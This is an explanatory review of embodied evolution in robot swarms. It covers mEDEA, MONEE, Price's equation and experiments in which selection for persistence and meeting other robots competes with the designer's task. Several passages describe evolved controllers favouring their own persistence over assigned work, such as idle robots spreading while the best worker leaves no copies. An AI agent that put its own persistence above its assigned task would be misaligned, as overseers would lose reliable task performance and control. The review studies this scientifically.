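# Selection by the environment in robots and AI agents that keep adapting: do survival drives emerge alongside the assigned task?

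## Robots that evolve while they work

In embodied evolution, a group of robots rewrites its own control programs while it works. Each robot runs a controller, usually a small neural network that turns sensor readings into movement, and carries a genome, the list of numbers that specifies that controller. Robots that meet pass their genomes to one another. From time to time, each robot replaces its controller with one built from a genome it has received, with a few random changes. No central computer decides which genomes spread. A genome spreads if the robots carrying it stay in operation and keep meeting other robots, so behaviour that helps a controller persist can become common even if the designer never specified it. The designer usually also assigns a task, such as collecting objects or patrolling an area, and much of the research concerns what happens when the task and the pressure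 to persist both shape the same population.

The older and still usual way of evolving a robot's controller keeps evolution separate from the robot's work. The procedure, which Floreano and Keller (2010) describe in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, starts with random genomes, scores each one on a task, breeds from the highest scorers with mutation, and repeats for some hundreds of generations. The scoring often happens in a simulator, because physical trials are slow. For example, Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved controllers for a pair of e-pucks (two-wheeled research robots about seven centimetres across) that had to find a feeding zone they could detect only by driving over it. A central program tested 48 genomes in six one-minute episodes each, kept the best ten unchanged, bred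 the rest from the best 25, and did this 150 times. This took about six hours in the simulator, compared with the thirty days of non-stop driving that one pair of real robots would have needed.

Evolution in simulation can settle on behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong about something, a problem known as the reality gap. Montes-Gonzalez, for example, found that a quirk of the physics engine made the simulated e-puck drive 5% too fast, and corrected this by making its wheels a millimetre smaller. After the search, the designer loads the winning genome into the robot and freezes it, so the controller cannot adjust if the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

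Embodied evolution uses neither a simulator nor frozen controllers. Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto (2018), in *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, the standard review of the field, define it by three features. It is decentralised, meaning that the robots themselves select and exchange genomes using local information. It is online, meaning that controllers change while the deployed robots operate. It is also parallel, meaning that two or more robots act and evolve at the same time in one environment.

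Some work described as embodied evolution only partly meets the definition. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) made simulated four-legged robots walk through a shared world to find partners, so movement affected mating. But a central program scored each robot alone beforehand and kept the generations synchronized.

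### The loop each robot runs

Bredeche and colleagues describe the process as one loop that each robot runs for itself. Most of the time, the robot's controller reads the sensors and drives the motors. If the designer has written an objective (the measure of task performance), the robot also keeps its own score, because no outside observer is there to do it. The score might count objects collected or collisions.

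When two robots come within range of each other, they may mate, which here means only sending or receiving a genome. Each robot transmits its genome, sometimes with its score, and stores the one it receives, though it may never use that genome. In many systems, robots do not decide whether to mate. They broadcast continually over a short range, and any robot that passes nearby receives the signal.

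The robot replaces its controller when, for example, a fixed time has passed or its energy has run out. To make the new controller, it selects one or more parents from its stored genomes and copies them with random mutations, sometimes combining two parents. The new controller then runs the robot until it is replaced in the same way.

The new controller starts wherever the old one stopped, which may be in a corner facing the wall. In a conventional experiment, someone would return the robot to its starting position before each test. Here nobody does, so a good controller can get a bad score because it started in a bad place. The usual defence is that luck averages out over many trials and many robots.

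Scoring is the only one of these steps that the loop can do without. If the robots pick parents at random instead, genomes still compete, because a genome that has reached many robots is in many stores and so has more chances to be picked. The mEDEA algorithm works this way.

### Eight robots and a lamp

The first physical system of this kind had a very simple task. In *Embodied Evolution*, Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002) built eight robots, each 12 centimetres across, and put them in a 130 by 200 centimetre pen with a lamp in the middle. The task was to reach the lamp. When a robot reached it, a built-in routine drove the robot back to a random spot at the edge of the pen, where it began again.

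The controller was a very small neural network with two inputs and two motor outputs. One input was a single bit indicating which of two light sensors was brighter, and the other was constant. Each of the four connection weights was a whole number from −8 to 7, which allowed 65,536 possible controllers. All weights started at zero, so the robots did not move at first.

Selection depended on a number that Watson and colleagues called energy. This number was separate from the robots' electrical power, which the pen's electrified floor supplied constantly, so no robot had to find its own power. Reaching the lamp added 127 units, up to a maximum of 255, and each broadcast used one unit. The more energy a robot had, the more often it broadcast a randomly chosen weight from its genome, changed by at most one, and the less likely it was to let an incoming weight overwrite its own. Robots that were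 good at reaching the lamp therefore broadcast their weights more often and were less likely to have them overwritten. This resistance to overwriting may matter as much as broadcasting, since a colleague's simulation suggested that good controllers do not last in the population without it.

Within twenty minutes, the eight robots together were reaching the lamp about four times a minute. By the end of the 140-minute runs, they were reaching it more often than robots with the best weights the experimenters could find by hand. The evidence for this advantage is only suggestive, since there were six runs of each and a rank test gave a 0.935 probability that the advantage was real. In many runs, the robots ended up approaching the lamp in loops, always turning the same way and changing only the radius. Their path was less direct than that of the hand-made controller, but they could drive faster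 without losing the light.

The layout of the pen also helped, because doing the task brought robots together. Two robots could exchange genes only when their bodies were within about four centimetres of each other. Successful robots all headed for the lamp, and each had the most to send just after it arrived. A robot that sat in a corner would have reached no others, however good its weights were. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the energy rule from that of the crowding, because the hardware could not record which robots exchanged genes.

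At the start of each run, Watson and colleagues placed the motionless robots in a tight cluster so that none would be cut off from the rest. They also warned that the need to avoid isolation creates its own selective pressure, which may interfere with the task.

### Measuring selection pressure

"Selection pressure" has an exact meaning, which goes back to the population geneticist George Price. Price (1970) showed that the change selection makes to the average of any trait, from one generation to the next, is

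change in mean trait = Cov(offspring, trait) / mean offspring

Cov is the covariance between the robots' number of offspring and their trait. It is calculated by multiplying how far each robot's number of offspring is above or below the average by how far its trait is above or below the average, then averaging these products over the population. If robots with more of the trait leave more offspring, the covariance is positive and the trait increases. A robot's offspring here are the copies of its genome in use after the replacement. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, which uses Price's equation, counts an individual among its own offspring if it is still alive at the end of the period, so a controller that keeps running counts as having left one copy.

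Another imaginary pen is like the one with the lamp, except that the pucks lie along the walls. Robots must stay near the walls to collect them, but they cross paths in the middle. Robot D spends most of its time in the middle and meets all the others. B and C also meet each other. A, the best worker, meets only D. Whenever two robots meet, they exchange genomes, and at the end each robot takes one genome from its store and copies it exactly.

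| Robot | Time in the middle | Pucks collected | Genomes in its store | Copies left if robots pick at random (one possible draw) | Copies left if robots pick the best score | Copies left if a central program breeds from the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 8 | D | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 40% | 6 | C, D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 60% | 4 | B, D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 2 | A, B, C | 2 | 0 + 1 | 0 |

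The four robots spend an average of 50% of their time in the middle, and individually lie at −30, −10, +10 and +30 points from that mean. With random picks, their numbers of copies lie at −1, 0, 0 and +1 from a mean of one. Multiplying each robot's two deviations gives 30, 0, 0 and 30, which average to 15, and dividing by the mean of one copy per robot leaves 15. The next set of controllers will therefore spend an average of 65% of its time in the middle. The same calculation for pucks gives −1.5, so the average haul drops from 5 to 3.5. Other draws give other numbers, but averaged over all of them, time in the middle rises by 12.5 points and the haul falls by 1.25. Idling in the middle increases because robots that do it more leave more copies, even though nobody selected for it.

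Now suppose the robots apply the objective as strictly as they can, each always taking the highest-scoring genome it has stored. D takes A's genome, B and C take each other's, and A has to take D's because it has no other. Every genome leaves one copy, so the covariance is zero and the haul stays at 5. A central program with access to all four scores would have raised it to 7 by breeding only from A and B. The objective is the same in both cases, but each robot can choose only from the genomes within its reach, and those depend on where the robots have been driving.

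Bredeche and colleagues distinguish the objective function, which the designer specifies, from selection pressure, which is whatever links a trait to how many copies of its genome a robot leaves. In embodied evolution, the environment and the rules of mating contribute to that pressure alongside the objective. Their review adds that the objective and the selection pressure can directly oppose each other when the task is risky or uses up resources that robots also need for survival and mating. *Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selective pressures in evolutionary robotics, notes that even in conventional methods the pressure never comes purely from the fitness function the user defined. But in those methods the surroundings can affect a genome's future only through its score, whereas a robot in embodied evolution can score well and still have no other robot to give its genome to.

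Recent theory still tends to assume selection by a performance score. *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) models agents that compare performance locally and are more likely to copy better performers, much as some robot swarms do. It leaves the physical interactions between robots as a challenge for later work.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing until someone measures the copies or models how they come about. The full version also has a second term for differences between parent and copy. The example set this term to zero, but mutation makes it non-zero in any real robot. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) points out that a covariance doesn't establish a cause either. In the imaginary pen, time in the middle correlates perfectly with collecting few pucks, so the calculation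 would fit selection for collecting few pucks equally well. Only the record of which robots met shows that meeting was what mattered. In a real experiment, the researcher would have to intervene, for instance by moving the pucks to the middle and seeing which trait then spreads.

### Behaviour, drive and conflict

Suppose the robots in an experiment start visiting a charger regularly. It would take different evidence to show that this habit evolved, that the robots want to survive, and that they will put survival before their work.

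The modest claim is that the robots show survival behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps a controller or its genome persist, regardless of the internal process that produces it. To support this claim, an experimenter has to show that blocking the behaviour makes the robots run for less time or leave fewer copies. To attribute the behaviour to environmental selection, the experimenter also needs a comparison population in which copying does not depend on staying alive or meeting other robots.

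In a conventional experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, robots evolved survival behaviour that the score did not directly reward. Each robot had a simulated battery that lasted 50 control steps in a trial of 150, and a black patch on the floor, near a light, recharged it instantly. The score rewarded fast wheels and distance from the walls, but not charging. After 200 generations, the best robots roamed widely, returned to the patch with about 10% of their charge left, and drove straight out again. Charging spread because a robot with a flat battery could no longer add to its score.

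A survival drive is broader: an internal goal, reward or valuation that makes an agent seek its own persistence across situations. The charging robots' networks combined battery level with a sense of location to time the return, which is more than a reflex, but the experiment tied this behaviour to one patch under one light. A test for a drive would change the means of survival while keeping the need for it. For example, the experimenter could disable the patch, let another spot charge the battery, and see whether the robot looks for another way to stay powered or keeps driving to the dead patch. The experimenter would also want to find the internal signal that represents staying in operation, alter it, and see whether behaviour in several different situations changes together.

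The lamp-seeking robots of 2002 were too simple to pass such a test. They had no battery sensor, no memory and no learning within a controller's lifetime. Selection might have made their controllers good at spreading, but a controller with four weights and one bit of input cannot assign value to anything. Agents that learn from rewards shaped by evolution are better candidates.

Testing the remaining claim, that persistence wins when it conflicts with the task, requires an actual conflict. The charging robots faced none during a trial, because an empty battery would have lowered their score, and in the lamp pen the same behaviour served both the job and mating. A proper test would make the task shorten an agent's lifetime or reduce its meetings with others, vary the size of that effect, and record whether the task or persistence gives way. It should also distinguish what a single agent does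 from what happens to the population. In the pen with the pucks, persistence won under random picking, since the genomes that spread were the ones that did little work. That could happen without any of the four robots having an inner aim. Conversely, an agent with a real survival drive might still put its task first every time.

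## How survival and mating select without any objective

The mEDEA algorithm (minimal environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation) is the loop of embodied evolution without the scoring. Bredeche and Montanier (2010) introduced it in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents* for robots that have to operate in a place their designer knows too little about to write an objective. In their view, such a population should become good at staying in operation before anyone gives it a task. Since the robots never compare scores, a behaviour can become common only through luck or environmental selection, which comes only from surviving and meeting other robots to pass genomes to.

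### The program each robot runs

Every robot starts with a random genome and runs the same short program:

1. Load the genome into the controller.
2. For a fixed lifetime, usually 400 time steps, drive around and broadcast the genome to any robot within a short range. A robot with no energy left does neither.
3. Meanwhile, store the genomes that arrive from other robots.
4. At the end of the lifetime, delete the robot's own genome.
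5. Pick one stored genome at random, change it slightly and adopt it. If the store is empty, stand still and wait for a genome to arrive.
6. Empty the store and begin again.

The change in step 5 adds a small random number to each of the controller's weights. The genome also contains a number that sets the typical size of these changes, and this number goes up or down by 35% when a genome passes to another robot. In the experiments it stayed near its minimum, so offspring closely resembled their parents. Selection depends on this resemblance because it can only build on inherited behaviour.

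Because of step 4, no genome can last by staying in one robot. If a robot spends its whole lifetime fully charged in an empty corner, its genome disappears at the end, and no copy exists anywhere else. If a robot meets ten others and then runs out of energy halfway through its lifetime, its genome is in ten stores and may end up controlling several robots. Energy affects a genome's spread only because a robot without power can't move or broadcast.

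The same robots continue from one lifetime to the next, but with different genomes. Lines of genomes, in which each genome is a slightly altered copy of the one before, persist or die out as they compete for the limited number of robots. Bredeche and Montanier borrow the biologist Richard Dawkins's picture of the selfish gene, in which bodies are the "vehicles" of genes.

They also note that a robot's need to cope with its environment, which they call an extrinsic motivation, may conflict with its genome's need to spread, which they call an intrinsic one. Both terms refer to pressures on the population. The robots have an energy sensor, but nothing in their controllers represents how many copies a genome has, so "motivation" here doesn't mean a survival drive.

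### Why a random pick still selects

The advantage of a genome that has reached many stores can be calculated. The average number of copies it leaves is

average copies = sum of 1 / (number of genomes in the store), over all robots that received it

Montanier and Bredeche, in *Evolution of Altruism and Spatial Dispersion*, illustrate this with three robots. One robot meets the other two, which never meet each other. Its genome is the only one in each of their stores, so it is certain to take over both robots and leaves two copies. The other two genomes share the first robot's store and leave half a copy each on average. In the imaginary pen with the pucks, the same calculation gives two copies for robot D, which met everyone, and a third of a copy for robot A, the best worker.

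The advantage disappears if every robot meets every other. In a population of N robots, each store then holds the N − 1 genomes of the others. Each genome has a 1/(N − 1) chance of being picked from each of the N − 1 stores that hold it, so it leaves an average of exactly one copy however its robot behaved. Selection therefore requires some robots to end their lifetimes with incomplete stores.

A single pick depends largely on chance, so a poor genome will sometimes be picked. But closely related genomes run on many robots at once and over many generations, so Bredeche and Montanier think a family of poor genomes is very unlikely to survive against better competitors. Chance matters more in small populations, where it can spread a behaviour to every robot without any selection, a process biologists call genetic drift. In their review, Bredeche and colleagues write that the field needs better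 tools for analysing these dynamics, and they recommend methods that population geneticists already use to tell selection from drift.

### A hundred robots that suddenly need food

Bredeche and Montanier first tested the algorithm on 100 simulated robots modelled on the e-puck. The arena measured 1,024 by 530 units and had a few obstacles. A robot could drive up to 800 units in a lifetime and transmit its genome to others within 32 units. Its controller was a neural network with 72 weights. The inputs were eight proximity sensors, the direction and distance of the nearest food, and the robot's energy level.

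For the first 75 generations, the robots needed no energy, and a robot stopped only if it had received no genome by the end of its lifetime. From then on, each robot used one unit of energy per step and could store at most 400, one lifetime's supply. The arena contained 2,000 food items worth 100 units each, so a robot had to find four per lifetime to replace the energy it used.

Bredeche and Montanier made the food grow back more slowly when more robots were active. With 50 robots or fewer, an item returned after 400 steps. With all 100, it took 4,000 steps, so the arena could supply at most 50 units per step, while the robots together used 100. By the same calculation, supply can match demand at about 79 robots, but only if robots eat every item as soon as it reappears. A population that had done well in the first half was therefore bound to shrink in the second.

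Over 100 runs, the number of active robots and the number of genomes each robot received rose during the first 75 generations. Both dropped after the switch and then recovered quickly. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues report this experiment in more detail in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*. They attribute the recovery to a few genomes that could already cope with the new conditions and spread because they had few competitors left. Three runs ended in extinction, all after the switch.

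The robots' movement also changed. Robots with genomes from the end of the first phase avoided obstacles but explored little. Those with genomes from the end of the second travelled long distances, which kept them from getting stuck where the food had run out. Under certain conditions, they also steered towards food they had detected, and when their energy was low, they favoured areas with few obstacles. This suggests that the energy reading influenced their steering, but the evidence comes from inspecting the robots' paths. A stronger test would be to give a robot a false energy reading and see whether its path changed.

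The average energy balance, the energy a robot harvested minus what it used, settled close to zero, which was enough to live on but far below the maximum. Bredeche and Montanier explain that a robot which harvested as much as possible might have less time to find mates. The food rule suggests another explanation. Whenever the number of robots recovered, food regrew more slowly and less was left for each robot, so the population would tend towards the size at which an average robot harvests just as much energy as it uses. In single runs, the number of active robots did rise and fall around a stable level.

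The population needed outside help to keep going. When a robot ran out of energy, the simulator gave it enough to wait for a new genome. Bredeche and Montanier compare this to a human stepping in, and use the number of active robots to measure how little help the population needed. The refilled robot lost its old genome and waited for a passing robot to supply another, so each failure also gave successful genomes a chance to spread. The review by Bredeche and colleagues cites this work as showing that environmental pressure alone can drive evolution towards self-sustaining behaviour. That is fair for the controllers that found enough food to last a lifetime, but not for the population as a whole, which depended on the refills.

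Bredeche and Montanier also made genomes from different generations compete directly, because counts of active robots don't prove that the genomes had become better at spreading. They drew ten generations from the same phase, took one random genome from each and copied it into ten robots. All the genomes started with the same energy. The researchers then turned mutation off, ran the algorithm for another 100 generations and counted the robots each genome controlled. Over more than 1,000 contests, later genomes did better than earlier ones in both phases.

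The contests show that the ability to spread had improved and that copies inherited it. They can't show which behaviour was responsible, and the experiment had no comparison population without environmental selection.

### Staying powered and meeting mates

In the 2010 experiment, a robot that travelled far in search of food also met more robots, so the two demands on its genome partly coincided. In *The Cost of Communication*, Steyven, Hart and Paechter (2015) put these demands in conflict by making communication use energy. Their simulated robots lost energy with every broadcast and slightly more with every genome they received. They broadcast only when another robot was in range, so meetings drained their energy. They started with enough energy for half a lifetime, and the arena held 75 energy pucks.

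With plain mEDEA, which has a fixed broadcasting rate, a robot could offset this power drain by collecting more pucks or by keeping away from others. Keeping away saves power but also stops the genome from spreading. Over 30 runs, these robots broadcast more and collected more pucks than those in Steyven and colleagues' other versions. Genomes that led robots to make up for the drain by foraging had evidently spread more than genomes that led them to avoid meetings.

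In one of the other versions, a robot with little energy broadcast less often. Steyven and colleagues had expected this to help, since it saves weak robots energy and favours the genomes of strong ones. But the robots collected the fewest pucks and built up energy more slowly, and fewer of them stayed active. Because they could save energy by staying silent, they were under less pressure to forage. A version that shortened the broadcasting range of weak robots also led to less foraging.

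The differences in survival were small. Communication used energy in all the versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much more the robots would have mixed if it had used none. The amount and value of the food also affect this balance.

### Gathering at a landmark that gives nothing

Removing energy from the experiment leaves only the pressure to meet other robots. In 2012, Bredeche and colleagues put simulated robots in an empty arena with what they called a sun at one end. The robots could sense its direction and distance, but it gave them no energy or other benefit. Every 50 generations, it moved to the opposite end.

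The experiment covered 213 combinations of population size (10 to 80 robots) and broadcasting range (three values), with 24 runs of each. An expert then examined one randomly chosen run per combination. In 59% of these runs, the whole population came to gather at the sun. In 8% it gathered away from the sun, and in 3% two groups with different habits lived side by side. In another 10% the robots did something else, such as following the walls, and in 20% they died out. Among runs with at least 50 robots, 85% ended with the whole population going towards the sun, although the robots had no way of agreeing on anything.

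The sun was useful because every robot could find it. A genome that drives its robot towards a place where others gather will reach many stores, and this advantage grows as more robots gather there. Any other place would do if enough robots went there, which is why some populations could settle at the far end. But robots there tended to collect in the corners, which may have split them up and made it a poorer meeting place. Drift could also have led a population to settle on one behaviour, but it doesn't explain why separate populations settled on the sun so much more often than on the far end.

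The extinctions happened mainly in small populations with a short broadcasting range. A robot that received no genome stopped, which left fewer moving robots for the rest to meet. Below a certain combination of population size and range, populations abruptly stopped being viable. In one run with 24 robots, a series of bad mutations wiped out the population at around generation 120, even though it had already reached a consensus on a habit.

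These robots crossed the arena to the sun, and crossed it again when the sun moved, even though a robot that ignored the sun would have run just as well for the rest of its lifetime. Going to the sun counts as survival behaviour because it helped the genome persist. What an agent values therefore can't safely be inferred from what it approaches, because selection can produce a strong attraction to something that is useful only as a meeting place.

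### Twenty real robots

Bredeche and colleagues then repeated the experiment with up to 20 real e-pucks at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, in an arena of 280 by 230 centimetres. Because the robots had no short-range radio, a camera system tracked their positions and a Wi-Fi network passed genomes between those that were close enough together. The same system sent each robot the sun's position, but each robot still ran the algorithm on its own board.

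The arena was so small that a robot could meet nearly all the others in one lifetime of about 70 seconds, which would have removed the selection pressure. Bredeche and colleagues therefore limited each robot's store to the first 17 genomes it received. This favoured genomes that reached other robots quickly, so the experimenters partly created the selection pressure themselves. They also simplified the neural network to save time, and gave a new random genome to any robot that had been idle for five generations. These restarts happened mostly in the early generations. After that, the robots met often enough to keep going without them.

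After 21 preliminary runs, Bredeche and colleagues carried out eight runs of 30 to 45 minutes each and described one, with 19 robots, in detail. A habit of going to the sun began forming in the first few minutes but suddenly broke down after 400 seconds, when the number of active robots fell to eight. The habit then returned more strongly, and from about 800 seconds the number rose until all 19 robots were active, most of them near the sun. When an experimenter moved the sun at 1,400 seconds, the number fell to 14, then recovered to 18 as the robots converged on the new position. The other seven runs were similar, though at times no consensus was visible.

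These runs show that the algorithm can work on poor hardware. The proximity sensors were so unreliable that the robots could hardly use them, and robots that collided dropped out of the network until they moved apart. But the trial could not show that real robots evolve to keep themselves charged, because there was no food to collect and no place to recharge. The batteries only limited how long a run could last. It is also hard to tell selection from drift with so few robots and little more than 25 generations in a run. The best sign of selection is that the number of active robots was highest when the population was following the sun.

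### Leaving food for others

An algorithm that rewards genomes for spreading has produced robots that leave food they could have eaten, though it might seem bound to produce robots that take all they can. This happened when the algorithm was used to model evolution in animals. *From Self-adaptive Collective Robotics to Artificial Evolutionary Ecology (and back)* (Bredeche and Montanier, 2013) describes this additional use.

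In 2011, Montanier and Bredeche, in *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons*, gave 100 simulated robots control over how much they ate. The arena contained 800 food items of up to 50 units each, and an extra output of the controller set the share of an item that the robot took. The more it took, the longer the item needed to grow back:

delay = (energy taken / 50) × maximum delay

A robot that takes 25 units instead of 50 halves the time the site stays empty. This doesn't let the site supply more energy per step, but it makes the next robot to pass more likely to find food.

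To measure restraint, Montanier and Bredeche counted the energy that a robot could have taken and did not:

restraint = min(50, free space in the battery) − energy taken

If the result is negative, it counts as zero. A robot that has space for 30 units and takes 20 scores 10. A robot with a full battery scores zero for leaving food, because it could not have stored any more energy.

Montanier and Bredeche tried 16 maximum regrowth delays between 25 and 400 steps, with 600 runs of 800 generations for each. When food grew back quickly, restraint stayed close to zero. From a maximum delay of about 100 steps, the robots began to leave some of their food, and they still did so in harsher settings, although fewer of them stayed active. Montanier and Bredeche call these robots "greedy but altruistic" because they held back only where taking everything would have endangered the population. The energy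 balance fell towards zero as the delay grew, which supports the view that scarce food, and not only the search for mates, had kept it near zero in the 2010 experiment.

The likely reason for the restraint is that neighbours are often relatives. Genomes travel only short distances and change little on the way, so the robot that finds the leftovers may well carry a close copy of the genome of the robot that left them. The biologist William Hamilton proposed that this kind of altruism can evolve when C/B < r, where C is the giver's loss, B is the receiver's benefit and r is how closely the two are related. A genome that makes its robot eat less can spread if enough of the benefit goes to copies of itself, so selection that favours only the spread of genomes can still produce altruistic robots.

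Montanier and Bredeche tested the role of relatedness by changing how robots picked their next genome. Each robot compared three of its stored genomes and adopted the one most similar to its previous genome, which kept related genomes together. Restraint roughly doubled, but the number of extinctions hardly changed and fewer robots stayed active, so the extra restraint did not help the population.

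The ordinary algorithm also failed to find the level of restraint that kept most robots running. In another test, Montanier and Bredeche took populations that had evolved with a maximum delay of 400 steps and cut the maximum to 200. Restraint dropped at once and the number of active robots rose. Then restraint slowly returned and the number of active robots fell again. They suggest that the algorithm trades some survival for stability, meaning that more genomes leave descendants, but say they don't fully understand why the better genomes failed to last. Environmental selection did not maximise survival for either single robots or the group.

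In their 2013 follow-up, Montanier and Bredeche made food steadily scarcer until every population died out. They compared robots that could evolve restraint with robots forced to leave either 5 or 40 of the 50 units in each food item, and ran each of the three versions 500 times. Where restraint could evolve, it stayed at zero while food was plentiful and rose to about 5 units soon after conditions worsened.

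The fixed rules also affected how the robots moved. When Montanier and Bredeche tested the evolved genomes under identical conditions, robots from the 40-unit populations stayed in smaller areas and met fewer others than robots from the 5-unit populations. The relatedness explanation predicts this, because a robot that stays close to where it received its genome is more likely to leave its food to relatives. The result also means that selection does not always favour meeting as many other robots as possible.

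More populations survived under the fixed 5-unit rule until the maximum delay reached about 3,600 steps, but populations under the fixed 40-unit rule did better between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps. Populations with evolved restraint seldom did best at any one level of scarcity, but they almost never did worse than both fixed-rule groups, and a few were among the last to die out.

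## Adding a task to environmental selection

Under mEDEA, robots become good at spreading their genomes, but they do useful work only if it helps them spread those genomes. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested a way to add a task while keeping environmental selection. They worried that selecting only by task score could fail where the task drains robots' batteries or keeps them out of communication range.

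Their algorithm, MONEE (multi-objective and open-ended evolution), applies the two kinds of selection one after the other. A genome must first reach a robot that is looking for a new controller. That robot then chooses among the genomes it has received by how well their senders did the task.

### Delivering a genome to an egg

While active, each robot does the task and broadcasts its genome. At the end of its lifetime, it stops and becomes an "egg", which collects genomes from active robots that pass by. After a fixed time, the robot picks one of these genomes as the parent of its next controller and becomes active again.

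In mEDEA, robots send and receive genomes at the same time. Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, point out that a robot spinning on the spot can therefore give its genome to every better robot that drives past. With an egg phase, the robots driving past don't receive genomes, so the spinning robot can reach only the eggs within its range.

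An active robot earns credits for doing the task, for example one for each puck it collects. When it delivers its genome, it also sends its current credit total. *MONEE* (Noskov, Haasdijk and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the algorithm, called this "parental investment", a biological term for what a parent gives up to look after its offspring. But Haasdijk and colleagues explain that the parent loses nothing, because the credits are only copied. A robot with 12 credits that reaches three eggs leaves 12 with each and still has 12 itself. If it had to divide its credits among the eggs, each extra delivery would leave fewer for the others.

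The egg records a robot's credits when the robot delivers its genome, so a genome delivered early in the robot's life carries few credits, even if the robot later does well. If the robot passes the same egg again, the egg updates the credit count but does not store a second copy of the genome.

### Counting the expected offspring

These rules give each genome an expected number of offspring:

expected offspring = sum of the chances of being picked, over all eggs reached

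This is the calculation used for mEDEA, except that with task selection the chance in each egg also depends on the credits of the genomes there. The 2014 experiment used rank-based selection, in which an egg sorts its genomes by credits and gives those with more credits a higher chance. Fernández Pérez and colleagues give a common formula for the genome in position i out of n:

chance = (n + 1 − i) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

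With two genomes, the better one has a chance of 2/3 and the other 1/3.

Suppose there are three active robots and three eggs, and each robot finishes collecting pucks before it makes any deliveries. A rover collects 4 pucks and reaches all three eggs. A forager collects 10 and reaches the first two eggs. A hoarder finds 16 in a remote corner and reaches no eggs.

| Robot | Pucks | Eggs reached | Expected offspring if eggs pick at random | Expected offspring if eggs pick by rank | Expected offspring if eggs always pick the best |
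|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2 | 1/3 + 1/3 + 1 = 1.67 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Forager | 10 | 1, 2 | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Hoarder | 16 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rank-based selection helps the forager, but the rover still has more expected offspring because its genome is the only one in the third egg. The forager overtakes it only if eggs always pick the best genome. The hoarder has no offspring under any of these rules, although it is the best worker. As a result, the parents of the new controllers averaged 6 pucks with random picks, 6.7 with rank-based selection and 8 when eggs always picked the best genome, compared with 10 for the three original robots.

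Fernández Pérez and colleagues tested how strongly robots should favour high-scoring genomes. They used a modified mEDEA on 50 simulated robots that had to either drive fast without hitting anything or collect food. For each task, they compared random selection, rank-based selection, always picking the best genome, and a binary tournament, in which the robot draws two genomes at random and takes the better one. They ran each version 30 times, for about 250 generations each time. Even a weak preference for high scores soon produced good performance, and stronger preferences worked better, especially for collecting food.

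In conventional evolution, designers usually avoid such strong selection because it makes the population too uniform. Fernández Pérez and colleagues suggest that this risk is smaller here because each robot chooses from a different set of genomes, which keeps the population varied. Each robot also kept its own old genome as a candidate, so even the hoarder could have reused its genome in its next controller. This weakens the pressure to meet other robots, so the experiment is better evidence about task selection than about how task and environmental selection balance.

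### A million steps of collecting pucks

For the 2014 experiment, Haasdijk and colleagues simulated 100 e-puck robots in a square arena about 330 robot lengths wide. The arena contained obstacles, 150 green pucks and 150 red ones. A robot collected a puck by driving over it, and a replacement appeared at a random location. The robots had different sensors for each colour, so they had to evolve the ability to collect green and red pucks separately.

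Each controller was active for about 2,000 steps, followed by an egg phase of 200 steps. A run lasted 1,000,000 steps, so each robot went through about 450 controllers. Haasdijk and colleagues ran MONEE 64 times and compared the results with a control in which eggs picked a parent at random.

The robots did not need energy, and collecting pucks did not change how long they lived. The environment therefore selected only for getting genomes to eggs. Haasdijk and colleagues measured this by counting the genomes that eggs received, leaving out repeat deliveries.

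With MONEE, the robots collected few pucks during the first 100,000 steps. The number then rose quickly and was still rising, though more slowly, at the end. In the control, robots collected far fewer, and only by accidentally running over them, so selection by credits made the robots better at collecting pucks.

The improvement did not reduce genome delivery. In both versions, deliveries were frequent at first because the robots started close together, became rarer as the robots spread out, and then recovered to about 40 per 1,000 steps. Deliveries recovered slightly faster with MONEE.

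Forty deliveries are few for a population of this size. With a cycle of about 2,200 steps, 100 robots enter the egg phase about 45 times per 1,000 steps, so an egg received roughly one genome on average. Many eggs must have received one or none. The credits could make a difference only in eggs with two or more genomes, but over hundreds of generations this task selection was evidently enough.

### An exchange rate between tasks

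Haasdijk and colleagues used two colours of puck because they expected real robots to have several tasks. If eggs simply added up all the credits, robots might do only the easiest task. MONEE therefore includes what its designers call a market mechanism, which makes credits for a task worth more when they are scarce. Noskov and colleagues give this formula, which each egg applies to the genomes it has received:

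exchange rate for a task = (all credits + number of tasks) / (credits for that task + 1)

The egg multiplies each genome's credits for a task by that task's rate and adds the results. Suppose one genome arrives with 8 green credits and another with 3 green and 3 red. The totals are 11 green and 3 red, so the rate is 16/12, or 1.33, for green and 16/4, or 4, for red. The first genome scores 10.7 and the second scores 16, even though its robot collected fewer pucks. Apart from the small constants in the formula, a genome's score depends on the sum of its shares of the egg's green and red credits.

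Noskov and colleagues tested the exchange rate in an arena with 50 blue pucks and 150 red ones, comparing 64 runs that used it with 64 that didn't. With the exchange rate, the proportion of collected pucks that were blue moved towards 25%, the same as in the arena. Without it, that proportion fell steadily as robots neglected the rarer colour.

In the 2014 experiment, where green and red pucks were equally common, populations collected similar numbers of each colour, and about the same total, with or without the exchange rate. Haasdijk and colleagues then favoured specialisation by slowing down robots that collected both colours. A robot with equal numbers of red and green pucks drove at half speed, while one that collected a single colour kept its full speed. Most populations now collected almost nothing but one colour without the exchange rate, but still collected roughly equal amounts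 of both with it.

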